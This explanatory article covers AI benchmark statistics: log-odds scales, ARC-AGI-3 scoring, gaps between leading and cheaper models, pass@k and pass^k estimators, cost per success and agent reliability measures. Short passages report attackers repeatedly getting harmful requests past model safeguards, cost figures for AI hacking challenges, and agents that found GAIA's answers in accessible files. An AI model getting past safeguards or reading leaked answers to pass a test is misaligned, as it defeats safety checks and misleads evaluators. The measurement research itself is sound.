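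When Epoch AI launched its index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. At that rate, gaining 14 points a year means a sevenfold increase in the time horizon every year. The same models therefore form a straight line on a chart of the index and an exponential curve on a chart of the time horizon. Epoch AI does not claim that everything people care about rises in step with the index. It takes the logarithm of the time horizon before testing whether progress has accelerated, because otherwise any steady doubling would look like acceleration. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which set out the approach behind the index, presents that approach partly as a way to detect rapid accelerations, and such a test is meaningful only once someone has defined a steady pace.

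A perfect score cannot be plotted on a log-odds scale, because its log-odds are infinite. In November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. This percentage measures how efficiently a system completes levels, not the share of trials it passes. Under the scoring rule in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for a completed level is the number of moves a typical good human player takes divided by the number the system takes, with the result squared. If the human needed 10 moves and the AI needed 100, the AI scores 1%. Later levels in a game count more, and a cap limits the reward for beating the human. The final score is the average over the games, of which there are 55 in the set for testing commercial models.

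The best model scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 in May. GPT-5.6 then reached 7.8% in early July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month, and GPT-6 reached 99.95% in September. Squaring the ratio probably exaggerates the jump, since a system that finishes every level with twice the human number of moves gets only 25%. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the models' behaviour also changed abruptly. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people even on games they could solve. Instead, once a leading model understood a game, it generally played about as efficiently as people do. This gives Wei's view some support, since counting moves gives partial credit for inefficient play.

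The test setup also had a large effect. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. This gain of 37 percentage points is smaller than the 62-point gain from March's best model to GPT-6 in the standard setup, but it is larger in log-odds (6.4 against 5.8). The scale of a chart therefore determines which gain looks larger.

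On a log-odds scale, GPT-6's score of 99.95% is 7.6 and GPT-6.2's score of 100% is infinite. Epoch AI's method avoids infinite values by treating any score above 99.9% as 99.9%, which caps the scale at 6.9 and would make the two models equal. If Epoch AI had chosen 99.99% instead, the cap would be 9.2.

A model that scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3 can still improve. GPT-6 Astra already needed 52% fewer moves per level than the human baseline, on average, and a future model that needed 80% fewer could score no higher than 100%. The ratio of a model's moves to the human baseline would show that improvement.

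### Gaps between leading and cheaper models

Whether cheaper models are catching up matters to regulators, because supervising a few large companies is much easier than supervising every developer who can match them. In November 2026, ARC Prize listed Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small 2 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 on ARC-AGI-1, 14 behind on ARC-AGI-2 and 97 behind on ARC-AGI-3. A report could therefore show a small gap or a huge one depending on which benchmark it cites, though some of the ARC-AGI-3 difference may come from the test setup.

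Fogelson and colleagues study what happens to such gaps in the long run. They imagine leading developers who keep multiplying their spending on training, and others who spend a constant amount and benefit only from better hardware and algorithms. Both groups' effective computing power, or compute, grows exponentially from a starting value C₀, as bᵗC₀ for the leaders and aᵗC₀ for the rest, with b > a > 1. A performance measure P is any smooth function of compute that never falls as compute grows. The theorem says that if P has an upper bound, then

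P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t → ∞

A percentage has an upper bound, so two groups that climb the same curve at different speeds approach the same limit. The gap between them must therefore eventually close, however capable the leaders become. This result doesn't establish when that will happen. The gap usually widens before it narrows, and that early period could be the one that matters for policy.

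Fogelson and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, the gap in a measure without an upper bound closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C. Very few useful measures grow that slowly. If a measure is proportional to log C, the gap keeps widening, since log(bᵗC₀) − log(aᵗC₀) = t log(b/a), which increases every year.

The number of nines is such a measure, if their argument about errors is right. They start from the formula of Schaeffer and colleagues, in which the success rate on an answer of L tokens is exp(−L × loss). When the loss is small, the error rate is close to L × loss. They count only the part of the loss that more compute can remove, which falls as A·C^(−α), with A and α constant and α now positive. Taking logarithms gives

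log(1/error) ≈ α log C − log(A·L)

so each halving of the error rate needs 2^(1/α) times the compute. With a standard estimate of α from 2022, that is roughly 90 times. One more nine, a tenfold cut in errors, would take about 3 million times the compute.

Recent progress has been much faster than this. The best error rate on ARC-AGI-2 fell from at most 10.8% in June 2026 to 4.2% in November. At 90 times the compute per halving, a fall from 10.8% to 4.2% would need more than 450 times the compute. By Fogelson and colleagues' own growth rates, the leading developers' effective compute grows about 11-fold a year, including better algorithms. Their formula counts only the gains from lower loss. It leaves out the gains from longer reasoning when answering and from training on similar puzzles, which ARC Prize believes has happened with its first two tests. The 90-fold figure is a poor forecast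 for a benchmark that developers are working on, but the contrast between the two scales does not depend on the exact figure.

Suppose, using the researchers' growth rates and the 90-fold figure, that the leaders and the cheaper models both start with a 10% error rate. After five years, the leaders are at 1.5% and the cheaper models at 3.6%. After ten years, the rates are 0.23% and 1.3%. Between those two points, the gap shrinks from about 2 percentage points to about 1, but the cheaper models go from making a little over twice as many errors as the leaders to over five times as many.

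Fogelson and colleagues draw two charts to make the same point with time horizons. They use published figures from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which the time horizon doubles every seven months. The cheaper models follow the same path at 55% of the speed, starting level with the leaders at GPT-4 in March 2023. One chart plots the gap in time horizon, and the other the gap in the success rate on tasks of fixed length. The researchers' formula gives these values:

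| Date | Time horizon, leading models | Time horizon, cheaper models | Success on one-hour tasks, leading models | Success on one-hour tasks, cheaper models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 6.3 hours | 1.0 hour | 83% | 49% |
| March 2033 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.97% | 97.4% |
| January 2040 | 46 million hours | 5,700 hours | over 99.99% | 99.94% |

The gap in success on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points in 2026 and then almost vanishes, while the gap in time horizon grows very rapidly. Fogelson and colleagues call the charts stylised estimates, not forecasts, and the 2040 time horizons are hard to take literally. They also note that leading companies may keep their best algorithms secret, which would slow the others down, or may run out of revenue to fund ever larger training runs, which would narrow the difference in compute.

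### What an improvement is worth

Fogelson and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell whether a gap is growing in a way that matters without saying what an improvement is worth, and to whom. They describe two programmers who use AI. One checks the AI's work every few hours and wants it to be right each time. Because a success rate cannot exceed 100%, this programmer will care less and less about having the newest model. The other wants to give the AI the longest task it can do at a tolerable error rate, and will keep paying for the leading model.

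In chess, for example, engines keep getting stronger against one another, but any cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion, so further progress doesn't help someone who only wants to beat humans. The harm from each error can also change while the error rate falls. If a model misbehaves half as often but each incident does three times the damage, the expected harm goes up by half.

This is a good objection to any chart whose maker cites the slope as evidence that progress is slowing, exploding or closing a gap. But a scale on which the trend has been straight is still useful for prediction, even if nobody has put a value on its units. If the Epoch index keeps rising by 14 points a year, a forecaster can estimate next year's index and convert it into an expected score on a particular benchmark, though this doesn't show whether the expected gain is large.

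Stretching the scale does not change which model leads, whether performance dipped, or how long after the leaders the cheaper models reach a given score. Fogelson and colleagues' two charts show the same delay, about 1.6 years in September 2026 and 4.5 years in March 2033, although the vertical gap shrinks in one chart and grows in the other. The delay is harder to measure near a ceiling, where many models have the same score, but people can measure it without agreeing on whether to plot percentages, log-odds or hours.

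For some dangers, the delay before cheaper models reach the same level is also the most useful figure. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that most of the harm from some abilities, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon, may come once a model is reliable at them. Further improvement would then matter less than how soon cheaper models become as reliable.

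## Success in at least one of several attempts

A language model's answers vary from run to run, so a model that fails a task may succeed if somebody runs it again. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

because the task stays unsolved only if all k attempts fail. A model with a 20% success rate has a pass@3 of 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%.

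### Estimating pass@k

The usual way of estimating pass@k comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who tested OpenAI's code-writing model Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with automatic tests. The measure itself is older. Kulal and colleagues had used it in 2019, making k attempts at each problem and counting the problems with at least one success. That gives a noisy result, because each problem contributes only a yes or a no. Chen and colleagues made n = 200 attempts at each problem, counted the c successes, and calculated

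pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. Suppose a model succeeds in 2 attempts out of 10. The ten attempts form 120 groups of three, and the eight failures form 56, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53.3%. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

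Putting the measured success rate into the first formula instead is a biased method. Here, the measured 20% would give 48.8%. To see the bias, suppose a model succeeds half the time, so its true pass@2 is 75%, and an evaluator makes two attempts. Both attempts fail a quarter of the time, and both methods then give 0%. Both attempts succeed another quarter of the time, and both methods then give 100%. In the remaining half of cases, one attempt succeeds, and the first formula gives 75% while the estimator gives 100%. On average, the first formula gives 62.5% and the estimator gives the correct 75%. The estimator is right on average for any n of at least k, because any k of the n independent attempts are themselves k independent attempts.

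Each attempt has to be a complete, separate run. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn against counting the automatic tests inside a single submission as attempts. A program that passes 4 of its 10 tests has failed the task, but counting those tests as attempts (n = 10, c = 4) gives a pass@5 of 97.6%.

Scores also depend on the model's settings. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8. A higher temperature makes the model's choice of words more random, and more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. A published pass@1 and pass@100 may therefore describe the same model under different settings.

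### How pass@k grows with k

If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, every further attempt multiplies the chance that all attempts have failed by 1 − p, so that chance falls exponentially. Benchmark averages improve much more slowly because tasks differ in difficulty. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems that Codex solved in 90%, 17% and 0.5% of single attempts. The table applies the formula to each problem and then incorrectly applies it to their average success rate.

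| Attempts | First problem | Second problem | Third problem | Average of the three | Formula applied to the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 17% | 0.5% | 35.8% | 35.8% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 84.5% | 4.9% | 63.1% | 98.8% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 39.4% | 79.8% | over 99.9% |

On the full benchmark, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100 attempts. If its chance of success had been 28.8% on every problem, ten attempts would have been enough to solve 97% of them.

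Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, made up to 10,000 attempts per problem. The small model Gemma-2B went from solving 0.02% of a set of competition programming problems to 7.1%. On SWE-bench Lite, which asks a model to fix real faults in published software, a DeepSeek model went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, when the best system on a single attempt scored 43%. But repetition doesn't always help, and the Pythia models solved none of the competition problems in 10,000 attempts. For most models and tasks, the average pass@k roughly followed

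−ln(pass@k) ≈ a·k^(−b)

with a and b positive. Once pass@k is high, the left side nearly equals the share of tasks still unsolved, so that share falls as a power of k.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* how failure rates that fall exponentially on each task can produce a power law across tasks. After k attempts, the model has solved most of the easier tasks, and the remaining failures come mainly from tasks with a success rate p below about 1/k. If the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the share of tasks that hard is proportional to k^(−b), so the overall failure rate follows a power law. They also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law in k implies this density of very hard tasks.

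A simple case is a benchmark whose tasks have success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The average failure rate after k attempts is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1 / (k + 1)

so 9 attempts leave 10% of the tasks unsolved, 99 leave 1% and 999 leave 0.1%. Each additional nine takes about ten times as many attempts. On a single task with a 50% success rate, an additional nine takes only 3.3 more attempts.

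The data fit this account. Schaeffer and colleagues studied 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests that attackers had repeatedly tried to get past the safeguards of several models. The failure rate on each item fell exponentially with the number of attempts, while the average across items generally followed a power law. The exception was a Llama 3 model for which attackers got every request past the safeguards within the allowed number of attempts. It had no tail of very hard requests, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

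Nobody can work out a benchmark's pass@100 from its pass@1 alone. An evaluator needs the success rate on each task, which is hardest to measure for the tasks that matter most at large k. A task that the model would solve once in 10,000 attempts will usually have no successes in 100, just like an impossible task. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore fit a curve to the whole distribution of success rates, including the number of tasks with no successes. On simulated data, this method estimated the exponent b with about a tenth of the error of extending the average curve.

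### One long attempt or ten short ones

Ten attempts usually use ten times as much compute as one, so a comparison of pass@10 with pass@1 partly measures the effect of extra compute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) held the total budget fixed at several million tokens per task. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, comparing one run that could use the whole budget with ten runs that could each use a tenth.

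| Benchmark | Kind of task | One long run | At least one success in ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics, with computer tools | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| TerminalBench | Work at a computer's command line | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions, no tools | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations, no tools | 50.1% | 78.4% |

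Restarting helped a lot on the two benchmarks where the model only answers questions. It helped little on the other three, where a model needs a long run to make progress. There, ten short runs did better than one long run only near the top of the budget. Newer models gained less from restarting. On FrontierMath, three of the four newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, although this test had only 12 problems.

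McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit as many answers as they liked within a run, and counted the run as a success if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra submissions added 25.2 percentage points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it was not. A programmer with a good set of tests can get such feedback, but someone with an open expert question rarely can. Even the 9.3-point gain overstates success, because a right answer counted even if the model later abandoned it. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

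The researchers recommend plotting success against computing power instead of reporting one score at one budget. On a set of 71 hacking challenges, the success rates of all ten models they examined were still rising at 50 million tokens per run. A score from a smaller budget would have understated what a well-funded attacker could do with the same models.

### Recognising the right answer

Pass@k suits users who can easily tell which attempt succeeded and who lose little from failed attempts. These often include programmers with thorough tests and mathematicians whose software checks proofs. Pass@k also suits an attacker who needs to break into one computer, since success is easy to recognise. For someone who needs every attempt to succeed, the better measure is pass^k, which falls as k grows.

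A high pass@k can be of little use without a way to recognise the right answer. Brown and colleagues had a Llama 3 model answer competition mathematics problems, then tried three automatic ways of choosing among its answers, such as taking the most common one. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The share for which the chosen answer was right rose much less, from 40.5% to 41.4% with the method that improved most. Taking the most common answer fails when the right answer is rare, however many attempts the model makes.

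Chen and colleagues found a similar gap with a version of Codex that solved 37.7% of problems in one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it wrote at least one program that passed the benchmark's tests for 77.5% of problems. When the researchers instead selected the program with the highest average probability under the model, that program passed for only 44.5%. A user without tests would get a success rate closer to 44.5%.

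Guessing also inflates pass@k. On a question with four options, random guesses have a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@10 of 94%. Guessing inflates it less on open questions. To check whether their model had reached right answers by luck, Brown and colleagues read 105 of its solutions to school-level mathematics problems. They found sound reasoning in over 90%, including most of those for problems it seldom solved. The answer key was wrong for one problem. The smaller of two Llama 3 models gave that wrong answer in some of its 10,000 attempts and got credit, while the larger model never gave it and so fell short of a perfect score.

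Faulty tests also inflate the success rate. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could pass a program on one run and fail it on another. A model with 250 attempts has many more chances to pass by luck than a model with one.

### Cost per success

If attempts are independent, a model needs 1/p of them on average to get its first success. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, use this to put a price on a correct answer:

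cost-of-pass = cost per attempt / success rate

A model that succeeds 2% of the time at $1 per attempt costs an average of $50 per success, while a model that succeeds half the time at $200 per attempt costs $400. The first model is cheaper for anyone who can recognise a success and can wait for one, even though it looks nearly useless on a chart of success rates.

The $50 cost per success is an average. The chance of at least one success in the first 50 attempts is 64%, and a user who wants a 95% chance has to budget for 149 attempts. Checking the results adds to the cost. If a person spends $10 worth of time checking each result, the average cost per success rises from $50 to $550.

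*When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, proposes the same measure and calls it "expected cost per success". It reports that a leading model exploited a badly used encryption scheme in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 each, or $224 per success. In a harder challenge, which required moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, the model succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. The successful runs in the second challenge cost only $7.15 each, because the model stops when it reaches the goal, so counting only those runs would greatly understate the cost of a success.

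Irregular argues that evaluators should treat such challenges as practically solved. This is reasonable when the attackers are criminals who target many systems at once, can retry freely and don't care which one they breach. It is much less reasonable when an attacker has one well-defended target, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders or end the attacker's access. Irregular makes this distinction itself, and adds that its test environments can differ from live systems with active defences. It also suggests publishing token counts beside the dollar amounts, because prices change.

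If a model never succeeds, its measured cost per success is infinite, and readers need to know how much the evaluator spent to interpret that figure. Irregular points out that a challenge still unsolved after $10,000 of attempts is very different from one the evaluator abandoned after $2.

Averages are as misleading for cost as they are for pass@k. At $1 per attempt, the three HumanEval problems in the first table would cost $1.11, $5.88 and $200 to solve, an average of $69, but dividing $1 by the average success rate gives $2.79. Erol and colleagues therefore calculate the cost separately for each problem and use a human expert's fee where the expert would be cheaper than any model. By this measure, the cost of solving problems from a competition mathematics benchmark halved about every 2.6 months between May 2024 and February 2025. Taking the most common of three or four answers did not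 lower the cost on any of their six benchmarks, because the extra attempts cost more than the added accuracy was worth.

### The hacking score of Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

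The success rate fell by about a tenth, while the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, so Moonshot could fairly say that the model fails twice as often. But attackers who download the weights can run the model as often as they like. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, two attempts per task would succeed 99.1% of the time without the filtering and 96.4% with it. The average number of attempts per success would rise from 1.10 to 1.23, making a successful attack about 12% more expensive.

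Attempts are probably not independent across the whole test, though, because some tasks are surely harder than others. If each version always failed the same tasks, a second attempt would leave the scores at 90.5% and 81%. With two separate attempts, the released model's true figure must lie between 81% and 96.4%, unless the attacker uses the first failure to improve the second attempt. Filtering could push the figure towards the lower end. If the removed material contained a technique that certain tasks require, the model may fail those tasks every time. McFadyen and colleagues found only small gains from restarting on computer-based tasks, which also suggests that failures tend to repeat, although each of their ten runs had only a tenth of the budget.

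The doubling may rest on very few tasks. The three scores, and the 85.7% that Moonshot reported for a rival DeepSeek model, all match whole numbers of successes out of 21. If the test had 21 tasks, the two versions failed two and four of them, a difference that could easily be luck. Running each task several times would show whether the filtered model fails at random or lacks particular skills. The filtering would stop an attacker who keeps trying only if the model lacks the skills needed.

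## Success in every attempt

Pass^k is the probability that an AI system succeeds at a task in all of k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

pass^k = p^k

An agent with a 90% success rate has a pass^8 of 43%, and one with a 99% success rate has a pass^8 of 92%. When failures are rare, the chance of at least one failure in k attempts is close to k times the error rate.

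*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the measure along with a test of customer-service agents for an airline and an online shop. A language model plays the customer, so the conversation differs from run to run even though the customer wants the same thing. The agent has to follow the company's policy while it looks up and changes records, and it passes if the database ends up in the right state. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 61.2% of the shop's tasks on average, but its pass^8 was just under 25%.

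### Estimating pass^k

To estimate pass^k for one task, an evaluator runs the task n times, counts the c successes and calculates

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes, and it mirrors the usual estimator of pass@k. *AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a system for testing agents in simulations, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 runs out of 10. Ten runs form 45 groups of eight, and only one contains no failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. Raising the measured success rate to the eighth power instead gives 0.8⁸, or 16.8%.

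The two answers differ because the second method in effect draws eight runs with replacement, so it can count the same success several times. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that reusing a run is not the same as making a new one, and show that the second method gives too high an answer on average unless the task always succeeds or always fails. The curve p^k bends upwards, so a lucky set of runs raises the estimate by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

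Suppose the agent's true success rate is 80%, so its true pass^8 is 16.8%. The table shows what an evaluator would find from ten runs.

| Successes in ten runs | How often this happens | C(c, 8) / C(10, 8) | (c / 10)⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 32% | 0% | 5.8% or less |
| 8 | 30% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 9 | 27% | 20% | 43.0% |
| 10 | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| Average over many tests | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

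The first method is right on average, but a single result from it says very little. Its standard error is 30 percentage points, and the second method's is 29. Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance of the first method:

variance = Σ [C(k, r) · C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)] · (p^(2k − r) − p^(2k)), summed over r from 1 to k

The fraction in square brackets is the chance that two randomly chosen groups of k runs have exactly r runs in common. Groups that share runs tend to succeed or fail together. In this example, any two groups of eight share at least six runs, so the 45 groups give much less information than 45 separate sets of eight runs would. Even with 100 runs of the task, the standard error would be about 7 points.

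*AgentWorld* takes the 2.2% estimate too literally in describing it as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the agent really succeeds 80% of the time, that chance is 16.8%. The estimator is useful for averaging over many tasks, which reduces its noise but would not reduce the other method's bias. On 100 tasks, each with an 80% success rate, both methods have a standard error of about 3 points, but the other method's estimates still centre on 28.7% rather than 16.8%.

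The choice of method affects published scores. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks in areas such as insurance and banking, with 20 runs per task. It uses the second method to calculate pass^20. When k equals the number of runs, the first method gives the share of tasks that the model solved in every run. GPT-5.4 solved 128 tasks in all 20 runs, so its score would be 25.2% under the first method, but its published pass^20 is 30.6%.

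### Tasks of mixed difficulty

An evaluator has to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results, because raising the benchmark's average success rate to the power k usually gives a much lower number. For example, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to the model's time horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

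Suppose GPT-5 succeeds half the time on each task with mixed results. Its average success rate is then 50%, and its pass^4 is 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/16, or about 35%.

| Attempts | pass^k | Average rate to the power k | pass@k | pass@k formula applied to the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 42% | 25% | 58% | 75% |
| 4 | 35% | 6% | 65% | 94% |
| 8 | 33% | 0.4% | 67% | 99.6% |

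GPT-5 solved a third of the tasks in every run, which keeps its pass^k from falling below a third, and it never solved another third, which keeps its pass@k from rising above two thirds. But METR made only six runs per task, and an agent with a 90% success rate on a task has a 53% chance of passing all six. GPT-5 would probably sometimes fail some of the tasks it solved in all six runs, in which case its true pass^k would keep falling at large k.

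The average success rate raised to the power k is the chance that an agent completes k different tasks, each drawn at random from the benchmark. If four users bring GPT-5 four randomly chosen tasks, the chance that it completes all four is about 6%, compared with 35% if they all bring the same randomly chosen task. So even a correctly estimated pass^8 gives the chance of satisfying eight users in a row only if they all bring the same task.

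*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposed standard for agent tests, cites "empirical testing" in which an agent might score 97% on pass@3 (at least one success in three attempts) and about 34% on pass^3 (success in all three). An agent that succeeds 70% of the time on every task would get these scores, since 1 − 0.3³ is 97.3% and 0.7³ is 34.3%. The figures were almost certainly calculated rather than measured, and the 63-point gap between them depends on the assumption that every task is equally hard.

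The gap between the share of tasks solved at least once in k tries (pass@k) and the share solved every time (pass^k) is smaller in practice than it would be if all tasks were equally hard. In *E-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools over many steps, the best model, Kimi-K3, averaged 73.8%. With equally hard tasks, that average would give a pass@3 of 98% and a pass^3 of 40%, a gap of 58 points. Its actual scores were 87.6% and 58.8%, a gap of 29 points. On the same assumption, GPT-4o's pass^8 on the τ-bench shop tasks would have been 2%, but it was almost 25%. The relative drop can still be large. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that coding agents' pass^3 scores were only a third to a half of their pass@3 scores, though many of those agents solved only about half the tasks even once in three tries.

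### Two models with similar averages

The Thinkingbox results show how differently models can arrive at similar averages.

| Model | Average success rate | Tasks solved in all 20 runs | Tasks solved in some runs | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

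GPT-5.4 has a higher average than GPT-6 Astra and solved 462 tasks at least once, compared with 360 for Astra. A user who can check the result and try again should prefer GPT-5.4. Astra solved 231 tasks in every attempt, compared with 128 for GPT-5.4, so it looks better for work that nobody will check.

A company gets that advantage only if it knows which tasks Astra always fails and can send them to somebody else. If it gives a model all 507 tasks, once each, it should expect about 211 failures from Astra and 176 from GPT-5.4, because the expected number of failures depends only on the average success rate.

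Training can make a model more consistent without adding many new abilities. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B on Thinkingbox before and after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. The average success rate rose by between 4 and 15 percentage points in all five business areas, but pass@20 hardly changed. They suggest that the training mainly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve sometimes. After training, the model did better on 69 of the 104 banking tasks and worse on 28, although fewer than half of all the changes were statistically significant.

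### Twelve measures of reliability

Pass^k combines how often an agent succeeds with how much its results vary. Rabanser and colleagues argue for measuring the variation separately. They describe an airline agent that approves a refund in three runs out of five and denies it in the other two, for the same request under the same policy. Customers in identical situations would get different answers, which could damage the airline's reputation and expose it to lawsuits. In *New Paper*, an essay on an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish accuracy, which concerns the rate of failures, from reliability, which concerns their nature.

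Their study of 15 models on GAIA and τ-bench uses twelve measures in four groups:

- Consistency covers results, actions and costs over five runs of each task. 
- Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. The researchers reworded the instructions, made software tools fail, and changed details such as date formats and field names. 
- Predictability concerns the agent's confidence in its own answer, which the researchers asked for after each task. 
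- Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules and how serious the violations are.

Every measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers' online leaderboard, lists each agent's values. The table compares the least and most accurate of the 15 agents.

| Measure | What a high score means | Least accurate agent (16.7%) | Most accurate agent (80.0%) |
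|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Runs of a task all succeed or all fail | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Action types | The agent uses the same mix of actions each time | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Action order | It takes them in the same order | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Resource use | Its costs and running time vary little | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Fault robustness | Tool failures do not lower its accuracy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Environment robustness | Changed formats do not lower its accuracy | 0.94 | 1.00 |
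| Prompt robustness | Reworded instructions do not lower its accuracy | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Calibration | Its confidence matches its success rate | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | It is more confident when it succeeds (0.5 is chance) | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Brier score (reversed) | Its confidence is close to 100% for successes and 0% for failures | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Compliance | It seldom breaks a rule | 0.67 | 0.99 |
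| Harm severity | Its violations are mild | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Overall reliability | | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The overall reliability score is the average of a consistency score, a robustness score and the reversed Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of new models brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest overall reliability on τ-bench, 0.89, with an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.83, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

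These results replace those of a preprint with two serious faults. First, its formula for outcome consistency gave a task 0 unless all its runs agreed, even if the agent succeeded in four runs out of five. The corrected formula, (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, gives that agent 0.36. Second, the agents could find GAIA's answers, in some cases in a file in a directory they could access and in others in copies of the benchmark online. Princeton says the researchers closed these routes for the final version and fixed a fault that had made agents fail every task with an Excel file.

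### Has reliability lagged behind accuracy?

An agent can improve without changing its outcome consistency score, because the score is as high for consistent failure as for consistent success. If an agent has the same success rate p on every task, its score is (2p − 1)². Raising p from 10% to 90% cuts the error rate from 90% to 10%, but the score is 0.64 in both cases.

Rabanser and colleagues write that they isolate the variation between runs from capability by dividing it by the maximum possible at a given accuracy. Their final formula instead divides by 0.25, the maximum across all accuracies, so the score still depends on accuracy. On the leaderboard, outcome consistency is 0.80 for the agent with 16.7% accuracy, 0.55 for one with 50.3%, and 0.85 for the one with 80.0%. Across all 15 agents, it correlates more strongly with how far accuracy is from 50% (0.78) than with accuracy itself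 (0.43).

The same scores give a rough estimate of how often a second run changes the result, since p(1 − p) = (1 − (2p − 1)²) / 4. With five runs, this estimate is on average a fifth below the true value, and the figures below correct for that.

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Chance of failing a task it has just solved | Chance of solving a task it has just failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 37% | 8% |
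| 50.3% | 0.55 | 28% | 28% |
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 6% | 23% |

The most accurate agent's successes are far more repeatable than the least accurate agent's, but its failures are less repeatable. Outcome consistency adds the two together, so these differences largely cancel out. A user who tries an agent on a task and then relies on it for the same task would notice a big improvement with the most accurate agent. A fixed list of tasks to avoid would be shorter for that agent, but harder to compile because its failures are less repeatable.

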